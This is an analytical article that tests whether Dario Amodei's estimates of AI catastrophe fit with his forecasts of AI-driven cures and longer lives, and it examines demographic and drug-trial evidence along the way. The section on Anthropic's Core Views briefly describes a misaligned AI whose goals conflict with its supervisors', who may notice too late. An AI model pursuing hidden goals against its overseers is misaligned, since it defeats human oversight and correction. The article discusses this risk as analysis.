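# Dario Amodei's catastrophe estimates and his essays on AI abundance: are they consistent?

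## Anthropic's chief executive and his first catastrophe figure, 2023

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. In October 2023 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent, and in September 2025 he put it at 25 percent. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about a future in which AI defeats most diseases and doubles the human lifespan within a decade. The question is how he can hold both views and go on building the technology.

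Amodei trained as a biophysicist. In an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*, he recalls working in computational neuroscience and on cancer biomarkers at Stanford before he turned to AI, so he has some first-hand experience of medical research. He went on to Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where he became vice president of research. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Michael Froman asked him why he had left OpenAI. Amodei began with scaling laws, which he and a group of colleagues had noticed in 2019 and 2020. A scaling law is a regular relation between the computing power and data used to train a model and how well the model performs. If the relation holds, a developer can make models predictably more capable by making them bigger.

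The group left at the end of 2020. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, and that by September 2023 the company was raising billions of dollars from Google, Salesforce and Amazon. Anthropic sells access to Claude, which competes directly with OpenAI's products. It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023), Anthropic's chief science officer, told US senators that he and his colleagues had founded the company "to build reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems".

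### Doom, misuse, misalignment and expected value

People who work on AI use the shorthand p(doom) for one person's probability that AI ends in disaster, but they disagree on what counts as disaster. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. One person's p(doom) can therefore depend on the definition. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method for training AI models on human feedback, gave a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI that makes human labor obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up" its future within the same ten years. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* lists both numbers on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues against building superintelligent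 AI.

The same collection lists a 2024 estimate of "more than 50 percent" from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Axios gives his estimate as 10 to 20 percent and quotes him saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". These estimates are guesses, so a gap of a few points between two of them means very little. Amodei's range was also unremarkable among his peers. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, said about 20 percent in 2023, and in a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended the main academic AI conferences, 48 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

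Amodei repeatedly mentions two routes to catastrophe, misalignment and misuse. A misaligned AI system has goals or behavior its developers did not intend. In misuse, the system follows instructions, but from people who want to, for example, build a biological weapon or seize power. The distinction also matters for medicine, because an obedient system that is very good at biology is useful to both a cancer researcher and a terrorist.

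In decision theory, the expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If AI brings a gain G when it goes well and a loss L when it goes badly, and the chance of its going badly is p, the expected value of building it is (1 − p) × G − p × L. This is positive whenever G is larger than L × p/(1 − p), so the gain has to exceed a ninth of the loss if p is 10 percent and a third of the loss if p is 25 percent. Someone who thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than the end of cancer is good will refuse to build AI at either probability, while someone who thinks the two are about equal in size will accept at either. The probability of catastrophe is therefore not enough to decide whether to build AI. This calculation also compares building AI with never building it, when the real alternative may be to build it later and more carefully.

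### What Amodei told Logan Bartlett

Amodei gave the 10 to 25 percent figure on The Logan Bartlett Show, a podcast whose host invests in software companies for the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures. The episode, *EP 82* (2023), came out on October 6, 2023 and runs for an hour and 49 minutes, much of it about OpenAI, Anthropic's business and what to expect from AI in 2024. The chapter on the "Probability of AI Catastrophe" starts at 1:38:03 and lasts less than three minutes. A chapter on misuse follows, and the last few minutes cover what the program's makers call "Dario's optimistic outlook on AI".

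*Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), an article on the conservative American media-criticism site NewsBusters, quotes Amodei at some length. He spoke of the "chance something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which he said "might be somewhat 10 to 25 percent". The "somewhat" is probably a mistranscription of "somewhere between". The technology newsletter Newcomer quoted the passage almost identically that month, but gave the range as between 10 and 25 percent.

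He saw a 75 to 90 percent chance that "this technology is developed and everything goes fine". If people could avoid the downsides, he thought, "curing cancer, extending human lifespan, solving problems like mental illness" was not "outside the scope of what this can do". NewsBusters put the percentage before the cures, and IBTimes UK printed the same remarks in the reverse order.

Amodei was already talking publicly about cures and longer lives a full year before the 2024 essay, in the same interview as the catastrophe figure. This rules out the simplest story of inconsistency, in which he was a pessimist in 2023 and became an optimist in 2024 when his company needed better publicity. He also discussed risks and benefits elsewhere that year. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that he gave this warning at a Fortune conference in July 2023. A long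 interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast the same year had one part on misuse and misalignment and another titled "What if AI goes well?".

Amodei's 2023 statement is more definite about catastrophe than about cures. He gives a number for the risk of catastrophe but describes the cures only as "not outside the scope". This commits him to very little, since something within a technology's scope can still have a 5 percent chance of happening, or take a century. He was prepared to promise much more in his 2024 essay, which lists diseases and sets a time limit.

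He also gave no date for the catastrophe and did not say what counts as "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", a phrase that covers extinction but would also cover a permanent dictatorship or a war that kills a billion people. NewsBusters nevertheless ran the story under a headline about a one-in-four chance of "Destroying Humans", which uses the top of his range and replaces his broad category with extinction. The two ranges add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for a middling result, such as an AI industry that disappoints everybody or a decade of mass unemployment that falls short of catastrophe. He may well have meant "fine" loosely enough to cover these, in which case a good part of the 75 to 90 percent represents outcomes that are not very good.

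If Anyone Builds It makes a more basic criticism of all such figures. It prefers several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society, because two people can give the same high number for different reasons. One may think the world cannot prevent a disaster, while the other thinks it could but won't. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent could be his forecast for a world that takes the precautions he recommends or for one that carries on as it is, and it is unclear from the quoted remarks which he meant.

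### "Core Views on AI Safety"

Anthropic had set out its position seven months before the interview, on March 8, 2023, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In the opening paragraph, the company's founders said they believed that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well". Both beliefs rest on the scaling laws. If models keep getting smarter as they get bigger, a system that can do most intellectual work may arrive within a decade. It would take such a system for AI either to transform medicine or to escape human control. Anthropic thought this picture was more likely right than wrong, and admitted that working in the industry might have biased its view.

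In the document, Anthropic compared the alignment problem to chess. A novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and people who try to supervise a system more competent than they are will have the same difficulty. If the system's goals conflict with theirs, they may find out too late. Anthropic wrote that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless.

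Anthropic did not commit to one answer on how hard it would be to learn to make AI safe, and instead described three possible scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are largely enough and the chance of a catastrophe from safety failures is very small, though misuse and shifts in international power remain dangers. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly smarter than humans, so nobody should build one, and Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and warn others. Anthropic cautioned that the pessimistic scenario might look just like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so it should always act as if it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had good evidence to the contrary.

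Anthropic attached no probabilities to the three worlds, but Amodei's figure from October puts some limits on them, because the overall chance of catastrophe is the sum of each world's probability multiplied by the risk in that world. As an invented example, suppose the optimistic world has a probability of 40 percent and a 5 percent risk (mostly from misuse), the intermediate world 45 percent and a 15 percent risk, and the pessimistic world 15 percent and a 70 percent risk. The total is about 19 percent, which is within Amodei's range. If 15 points move from the optimistic world to the pessimistic one, the total rises to 29 percent, which is outside it. On assumptions like these, Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent implies that he thinks safety is probably a solvable problem. He also leaves a real chance that it isn't, as the March 2023 document does. The figure and the document are only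 loosely consistent, though, since the 70 percent in the example depends entirely on whether anyone would heed a warning.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI risk "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". Other readers see a contradiction in the same record. They disagree partly because "consistent" can refer to his probabilities, his conduct or his emphasis.

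Probabilities are consistent if they can all be true together. A 25 percent chance of disaster and a 75 percent chance of cures are consistent, just as an operation can have a 75 percent chance of curing a patient and a 25 percent chance of killing them. The chance of cures equals the chance that things go fine multiplied by the chance of cures given that they go fine. If that second chance were one half, Amodei's 2023 ranges would imply a 37.5 to 45 percent chance of the cures he mentioned. He would contradict himself only if his probabilities for cures and catastrophe added up to more than 100 percent, and even then the cures might come first and the catastrophe afterwards. The consistency of his later statements therefore depends on whether he forecasts the benefits outright or only on the condition that the dangers have been dealt with. In 2025, when he put the chance of disaster at 25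 percent, TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* emphasized his bet on the other 75 percent.

Amodei's conduct is a harder test of consistency than his stated probabilities, because someone can hold coherent probabilities and act as though he did not believe them. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field immediately. Amodei's figure is two to five times that, though he did not equate catastrophe with extinction. Anthropic argues in "Core Views" that safety research needs the most advanced models. Some dangers may appear only in systems near the human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who work with them can prove it. Anthropic conceded that the same research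 might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it did not estimate the size of the benefit or the risk.

The independent researcher Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of reading notes on the document, found it "awfully unpersuasive" for a related reason. He objected that Anthropic did not discuss the enormous incentives its founders, funders and employees all face to go faster. This seems right. Anthropic does warn in the document that competition could lead "corporations or nations" to deploy untrustworthy systems, but it does not ask why it would be an exception. Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for safety research, which meant giving up a head start, although it released the model once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also promised to make public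 commitments to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if safety standards could be met. The result was its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Bartlett was asking Amodei about by October. In September 2026 Amodei went further and called for the whole industry to slow down, according to the CEOInterviews.AI profile *Dario Amodei*.

A speaker can also vary the emphasis, stressing the danger to legislators and the cures to investors, without saying anything false. In 2025, Froman told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission "all marketing". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, read the January 2026 essay as both a warning and marketing. By September 2026 the accusation had become specific. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took an Anthropic researcher's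 alarming post for fear marketing, weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public.

Any accusation that Amodei changes his message to suit his audience has to start from what he said on each occasion. The 2023 interview is weak evidence for it, because he discussed both the danger and the cures on the same investor's podcast. The press emphasized the danger afterwards. Newcomer used only the catastrophe figure, to introduce a podcast episode about doomsday scenarios, and NewsBusters put extinction in the headline and the cures further down.

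He has also objected to the labels. He told Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025) what he thought of people who call him a doomer, an answer in which, as Fortune (2025) reported, he spoke of his father's death. When Jim VandeHei of Axios asked for his p(doom) that September, he replied "I really hate that term" and then gave a number anyway, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered the essay on risk, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on the day it appeared. The main statements after 2023 are these:

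| Date | Occasion | What Amodei said |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Amodei denies being a "doomer" and describes what AI could do "if everything goes right" |
| July 30, 2025 | Interview, Big Technology Podcast | He answers the people who call him a doomer |
| September 17, 2025 | On stage at the Axios AI+ DC Summit | A 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios) |
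| January 26, 2026 | Essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Amodei sets out the dangers of advanced AI and urges readers to avoid "doomerism" |
| September 12, 2026 | Essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | He proposes independent evaluators inside AI companies, shared safety standards across the industry and international agreements |

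## October 2024: the forecasts of cured disease and doubled lifespans

A year after telling Bartlett that cures were within the scope of AI, Amodei gave a timeframe for them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he predicts that medicine will advance as far in 5 to 10 years as human scientists alone would take it in 50 to 100. Those 5 to 10 years start only once a particular kind of AI exists, so the forecast depends heavily on how he defines that AI.

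### Powerful AI and the returns to intelligence

Amodei writes of "powerful AI" because he finds the usual term, artificial general intelligence, imprecise and laden with science-fiction associations. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as ordering laboratory supplies or giving people instructions, and do it better than the most capable humans. It works alone on a task for hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work on separate problems or together on one. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

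Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer, and he set timing aside for the rest of the essay. If it arrived in 2026, the cures would follow between about 2031 and 2036. A later arrival would push back all the dates without affecting the argument.

Amodei rejects two common views of what would happen next and thinks the truth lies between them, varying from task to task. One view is that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days, but experiments and construction take time however clever the planner is. The other is that missing data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that more intelligence would add very little. Because the answer depends on the task, he borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. If an air force has run out of planes, hiring more pilots gains it nothing, so the marginal return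 to pilots is zero. Amodei wants to ask how much more or better thinking would speed up a given task, and what else would be in short supply once thinking was plentiful.

He lists five limiting factors. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and animals age at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligence would be in much the same position until it had a bigger accelerator. The third is the intrinsic complexity of some systems. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets you predict only slightly further ahead. The fourth is constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials, people's habits and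 the behavior of governments. The fifth is physical law, which intelligence cannot change.

Amodei expects most of these limits to hold intelligence back severely at first but less over time, because a very capable AI might invent laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, or help improve the clinical trial system. He thinks AI will probably build better AI, but that this will speed up science less than people imagine, because a smarter AI can do little for a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow.

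### The compressed 21st century

Amodei thinks the main limits on progress in biology are data, the speed of the physical world and intrinsic complexity, plus human constraints once clinical trials begin. Many biologists have doubted for years that AI can do much about these limits, arguing that a program can analyze their data but can't produce better data. Amodei replies that they are thinking of the wrong kind of AI, and that he means a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs lab robots or human assistants to run them, and invents new measurement methods.

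Amodei bases his forecast on an estimate that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools or techniques that scientists can use on many problems. His examples include CRISPR, a method of editing genes; mRNA vaccines, which scientists can quickly adapt to new diseases; and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a cancer. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten a year, AI would make as many in 5 to 10 years as human scientists would in 50 to 100. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century".

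Amodei gives four reasons for the factor of ten, which is a guess. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than a long random search. Many discoveries came years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded, so money doesn't seem to have been the main limit on progress. And many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large enough workforce could pursue them at the same time. Lockwood, in reading notes on the essay, found the argument about repeat discoverers "powerfully compelling".

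This argument is weaker than it looks. Researchers who have made one great discovery attract better students, equipment and funding, which helps them make the next one even if they are no cleverer than their rivals. The CRISPR example also relies on hindsight. Someone could have had that idea in 1990, but they could also have had many other good ideas about bacteria, and only experiments would have shown which one worked. Amodei's reasons make a large speedup plausible, but they don't show why it would be tenfold in particular.

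Ten times the discoveries would also not necessarily produce ten times the progress. If major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and AI speeds up only that half, the overall rate rises to 5.5 times its old level (half of ten plus half of one), and 5 to 10 years bring about 27 to 55 years of progress. Amodei gets the full 50 to 100 years by assuming that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries.

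Testing is the most obvious step that might not speed up as much. If a treatment takes five years to discover and five to test, and AI cuts discovery to six months, patients still wait five and a half years. The delay matters less if researchers can test many treatments at once, because after the initial wait ten times as many arrive each year. It matters a great deal if each treatment has to build on the results of the last one.

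This distinction between a fixed delay and a rate explains an odd pair of statements in the essay. Amodei is very skeptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. He thinks that experiments take a minimum amount of time and that scientists have to repeat them a certain number of times, so the first year can produce very little. After that, the number of parallel projects sets the pace. Lockwood agreed entirely.

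Clinical trials impose the longest fixed delay, but Amodei argues that better drugs need shorter trials. A typical cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need a huge trial to detect so small a benefit. As a rule of thumb, a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei assumes that a really effective drug would take about a year from start to finish, with a few attempts for each disease. However, the vaccines were an unusually favorable case. Infections were so common in 2020 that researchers could see within months whether vaccinated people were catching the disease less often. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's could work just as well and still take years to test, since participants would have to grow old enough to fall ill.

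### Cancer, infections and mental illness

Amodei's health forecasts all refer to the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives:

| Area | Forecast | Reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving hospital strains may hold out, and eradication depends on poverty |
| Cancer | Reductions of 95 percent or more in both deaths and new cases | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
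| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and a successor to CRISPR may cure most existing patients | Diseases that affect cells all over the body may come last |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Better treatment | Amodei expects most of these to be easier than cancer |
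| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatments for most conditions, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and PTSD | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure, such as psychopathy, may be harder |
| Aging | A human lifespan of 150 | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the 5 to 10 years |

Amodei describes the physical-health forecasts as a guide to "the general level of radicalism we should expect". He says he used no rigorous method to make them and that they are almost certainly wrong in the details. Some of the forecasts are better founded than others.

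Amodei's cancer forecast extends an existing trend. Death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for several decades, and he concludes that human scientists are already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, the death rate would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, and a 95 percent fall would take almost 150 years. A compressed century would therefore fall somewhat short of the 95 percent he forecasts, which makes his forecast for deaths ambitious but not far out of line with the past. The trend covers only deaths, so it gives less support to his forecast of an equal fall in new cases.

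No such trend supports the forecast for mental illness. Amodei argues that human scientists would probably cure or prevent most of it within 100 years, and that AI could therefore do so in 5 to 10. The second step is the same compression as before, but the first is only his opinion. He admits that he is not an expert in psychiatric disease, since his work in neuroscience was building probes to study small groups of neurons. He does argue that the field is ready for rapid progress, because researchers can experiment on artificial neural networks far more easily than on brains. He says that scientists have already found in mice a computational mechanism that AI researchers first discovered in a model, but that finding is still far from a cure for schizophrenia.

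### From 40 to 75 to 150

Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century. Amodei reasons that a compressed 21st century would double it again, to 150, and calls this "on trend".

The extrapolation depends on treating the past gain as a multiplication. If life expectancy instead rose by another 35 years, as it did in the 20th century, it would reach 110. Demographers who believe in a steady trend also generally describe it as an addition. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known version, by Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, who found in 2002 that female life expectancy in the record-holding country had risen by three months a year for 160 years. At that rate, life expectancy would rise by 25 years per century and take 300 years to go from 75 to 150.

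A more basic objection is that most of the past gain in life expectancy came from fewer people dying young. If a third of children die soon after birth and everyone else dies at 60, life expectancy is 40. Saving all the children raises it to 60 without extending any adult's life, and a society can make this gain only once.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, measured how much each age group contributed to the rise in cohort life expectancy, the average length of life of people born in a particular year. In Switzerland it rose by 0.52 years with each new birth year between 1900 and 1938. Lower mortality before the age of five contributed 0.24 years of this, and lower mortality after 60 contributed 0.11. For people born between 1939 and 2000, they forecast a smaller gain of 0.20 years per birth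 year, mainly because so few young children now die. Even if death rates fell twice as fast as they forecast, the gain would be only 0.32 years. They studied 23 rich countries with six forecasting methods, and none of the forecasts showed life expectancy reaching 100 for any of these generations.

The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and three co-authors reached a similar conclusion in *Nature Aging* in October 2024, the month of Amodei's essay. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest lives, as well as Hong Kong and the United States. Gains in life expectancy slowed almost everywhere. Even in Hong Kong, where people live longest, the researchers expected only 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100. They also calculated that if life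 expectancy had kept rising at its old pace, 6 percent of Japanese women would live to 150. Olshansky hoped readers would find this result ridiculous, while Amodei was forecasting 150 as the average lifespan.

Each extra year also becomes harder to gain. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from a non-profit foundation that promotes longevity research, gives more of the study's calculations. Death rates at all ages would have to fall by about a fifth to raise women's life expectancy from 88 to 89, and medicine would have to cure or eliminate most of today's major causes of death to raise it to 110.

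Amodei does forecast the end of most major causes of death. If he is right about cancer, Alzheimer's disease, infections and heart disease, Olshansky's calculation puts life expectancy at around 110. The remaining 40 years would have to come from slowing aging itself.

Amodei acknowledges in the essay that past gains in lifespan came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, and that future ones will need other methods. He answers this objection in a footnote by looking at the trend "from a greater distance". He argues that a smooth trend in anything complex is always the sum of very different components, so human science would probably find some way to continue this one even though the details change.

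Amodei's belief that progress can continue by new means has a good precedent. Bonnet and colleagues recall that in the 1960s many experts thought life expectancy could rise little further, because rich countries had almost eliminated deaths from infectious disease. Then doctors learned to prevent and treat heart disease much better, and life expectancy kept rising. Bonnet and colleagues also found that the slowdown is uneven across 450 regions of Western Europe. Overall, annual gains fell to about 55 days for men and 35 for women by 2018–2019, but in the leading regions they stayed fairly steady at about two and a half months for men and one and a half for women. This supports Amodei's belief but not a lifespan of 150, because even the leading regions' pace would add only about 21 years for men and 12 or 13 for women in a century.

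The forecast therefore needs a biological breakthrough, and the demographers' data can't rule one out. Olshansky and his co-authors wrote that their limits "are not brick walls" and left room for treatments that target aging. Aubrey de Grey, who runs a foundation for longevity research, complained in *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* that they called such breakthroughs implausible without giving a reason. In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Both men agreed from the start that Austad could win only with a breakthrough against aging.

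Amodei's biological evidence is that some turtles live for 200 years and that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. Blagosklonny (2021) similarly argues in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* that restricted diets, genetic changes and the drug rapamycin postpone the diseases of old age in animals and extend their maximum lifespan, though nobody has yet put such anti-aging treatments into practice in people. William Mair, a professor of molecular metabolism, notes in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024) that average human life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019 but maximum lifespan did not. The animal results show that aging can be treated, but they fall short of a doubling. A drug that extended human life by 50 percent, as the best of these drugs does in rats, would raise an average lifespan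 of 75 to about 112.

Any such drug would also be very slow to test. Amodei says researchers will need reliable biomarkers of aging, measurements that show within a few years whether a treatment is slowing the process. They would also have to be measurements that a drug couldn't improve without making people live longer. In another footnote, he concedes that medicine might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years without anybody knowing it yet. For example, a person who is 80 when the treatment arrives in 2035 would not turn 150 until 2105.

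The doubled lifespan is the weakest of his health forecasts, but the others don't depend on it. A world without most cancer, Alzheimer's disease and mental illness would be far better than today's even if people still died at 100.

### Poverty, government and work

The essay covers five areas, and Amodei is most confident about the first two, biology and neuroscience. He expects greater intelligence to advance technology a great deal, whereas economies and governments consist largely of the human constraints he lists.

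He is optimistic about getting the new treatments to poor countries, partly because public health campaigns have already eradicated smallpox, and he guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He is "hopeful, though not confident" about their economic growth. His dream scenario is growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world, which would make an economy about six times as large in ten years. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. The only precedent he offers is the 10 percent a year that several East Asian economies managed in the late 20th century, and he notes that corruption and weak institutions are obstacles elsewhere.

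Amodei is much less hopeful about peace and government than about health. He sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favor democracy as he thinks it will favor health, because both sides in a conflict can use it. He thinks it may even help dictators more, since it improves propaganda and surveillance. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He proposes that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, and offer other countries a share of the benefits for their support. Unlike his medical forecasts, which don't depend on who governs, his political forecast requires one side to win.

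Amodei discusses work and meaning last and calls this the hardest of the five questions. He isn't necessarily more pessimistic about it, but he finds it harder to predict. He thinks people will still find meaning in relationships and in difficult projects, even if an AI could do the projects better. He worries more about how people will earn a living. For a while, he expects people to specialize in whatever AI does less well, but in the long run he thinks AI will become so capable and cheap that the present economic system no longer makes sense. He says a universal basic income is probably only a small part of the answer, and that nobody has yet worked out the rest.

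His forecasts become vaguer where they depend most on what people decide to do. This is reasonable, and it makes the essay more careful than its reputation as a utopian tract suggests. He is surest of the medical gains, so the benefit side of the expected-value calculation consists mostly of health, plus a less certain amount of prosperity. He promises very little about freedom or peace.

Amodei attaches no probability to these forecasts. He describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right". He opens the essay by naming risk as the only obstacle to a good future, but near the end he says he doesn't know whether his vision is realistic. Suppose, for illustration, that AI avoids catastrophe with a probability of 75 to 90 percent, as Amodei said in 2023, and that each of the five areas then has an independent 80 percent chance of turning out as he hopes. The chance that all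 five do is 25 to 29 percent. The areas are not independent, because a world that handles AI well in one respect is more likely to do so in the others, so the combined chance would be higher. Even so, someone could be very optimistic about each part of the essay and still think that the whole probably won't happen.

The forecast is conditional, so it can't contradict the catastrophe figure, but this also makes it hard to prove wrong. If the cures fail to appear by 2036, Amodei can say that powerful AI came late or that something did not go right.

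### AI-designed drugs in trials by late 2026

AI has so far sped up the search for new drugs, but it has not been shown to produce drugs that work better. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), last checked in November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The closest is zasocitinib, which the FDA should decide on in early 2027. Even if it is approved, its status as the first AI-discovered drug would be disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and the industry has no agreed standard for calling a drug AI-discovered.

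New drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with the alternative in hundreds or thousands of patients. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) summarizes a peer-reviewed analysis from 2024 that put the success rate of AI-discovered molecules at 80 to 90 percent in Phase 1, well above the industry average, and at 40 percent in Phase 2, about the same as for other drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* does report an advantage in Phase 2, with 45 percent of drugs advancing at AI-based companies against 29 percent across the industry. Both sets of figures rest on limited data.

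Success in Phase 1 mostly shows that a molecule is safe enough to keep testing. If AI raised the Phase 1 success rate alone from the usual 70 percent to 85 percent, about a fifth more candidates would reach approval. That would be worth a lot of money to drug companies, but it is far less than a tenfold acceleration. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the early advantage may not hold up in later trials, and mentions a drug for the nerve disease ALS, identified with AI by Verge Genomics, that failed to get beyond an early-stage trial. Ren Feng, co-chief executive of the drug developer Insilico Medicine, has a commercial interest in saying that AI-developed drugs succeed more often, but he told City News Service that they have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few of them have finished late-stage trials.

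Insilico has the most striking result so far, a drug called rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, describes it as the first drug to complete a Phase 2a trial after AI had both chosen its biological target and designed the molecule. In the trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, patients' lung capacity improved more at higher doses. This is evidence that AI can find a new way to treat a disease, but it comes from a single trial that enrolled only 71 patients.

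Amodei hoped that simulations might one day reduce the need for repeated trials, and a few companies are now attempting this. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes a Danish start-up, BioinvestGPT, that simulates patients and gave Reuters its predictions for several major drug trials before the results came out. Five out of six have been right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in nine, so the record is promising but far from conclusive. The Nobel laureate chemist Michael Levitt said in Shanghai in 2026 that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. About 12 percent of drug candidates are approved, a rate that has barely changed in decades.

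None of this tests Amodei's forecast directly, because the forecast period starts with powerful AI, and he specifically excluded AI that merely analyzes data for human biologists. The evidence does test his list of limiting factors, which looks right so far. Insilico took 18 months to get from a biological target to a drug candidate, a stage that usually takes three or four years. Its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib began in September 2026 with a plan to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each, and Insilico expects it to run until the end of 2029. One such trial would take about a third of a ten-year compressed century, or two-thirds of a five-year one.

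## October 2024: the argument that risk is the main obstacle to a very good future

Amodei opens *Machines of Loving Grace* by saying he is not a pessimist, though people take him for one because he and Anthropic discuss AI's risks so much. He focuses on the risks partly because he sees them as "the only thing standing between us" and a very good future. He thinks most people underestimate both how much good AI could do and how bad the risks could be.

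Amodei says he worries about the risks because he is so hopeful about everything else. This goes further than saying that a catastrophe estimate and a list of predicted cures can both be true.

### The leverage argument

Amodei gives four reasons for talking more about risks than benefits. Three of them are about how people in AI come across. A company that praises its own technology can sound like a propagandist, its leaders can sound like prophets, and talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people take the whole subject less seriously. The remaining reason, which he calls "Maximize leverage", is about what actually changes the future. He states it in two sentences, and it has these steps:

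1. Powerful market forces will bring about AI and many of its benefits, though not all of them, unless the risks derail everything.
2. The risks are not predetermined, and people's actions can greatly change how likely they are.
3. People should put their effort where it makes the most difference.
4. People who want a good future should therefore concentrate on the risks.

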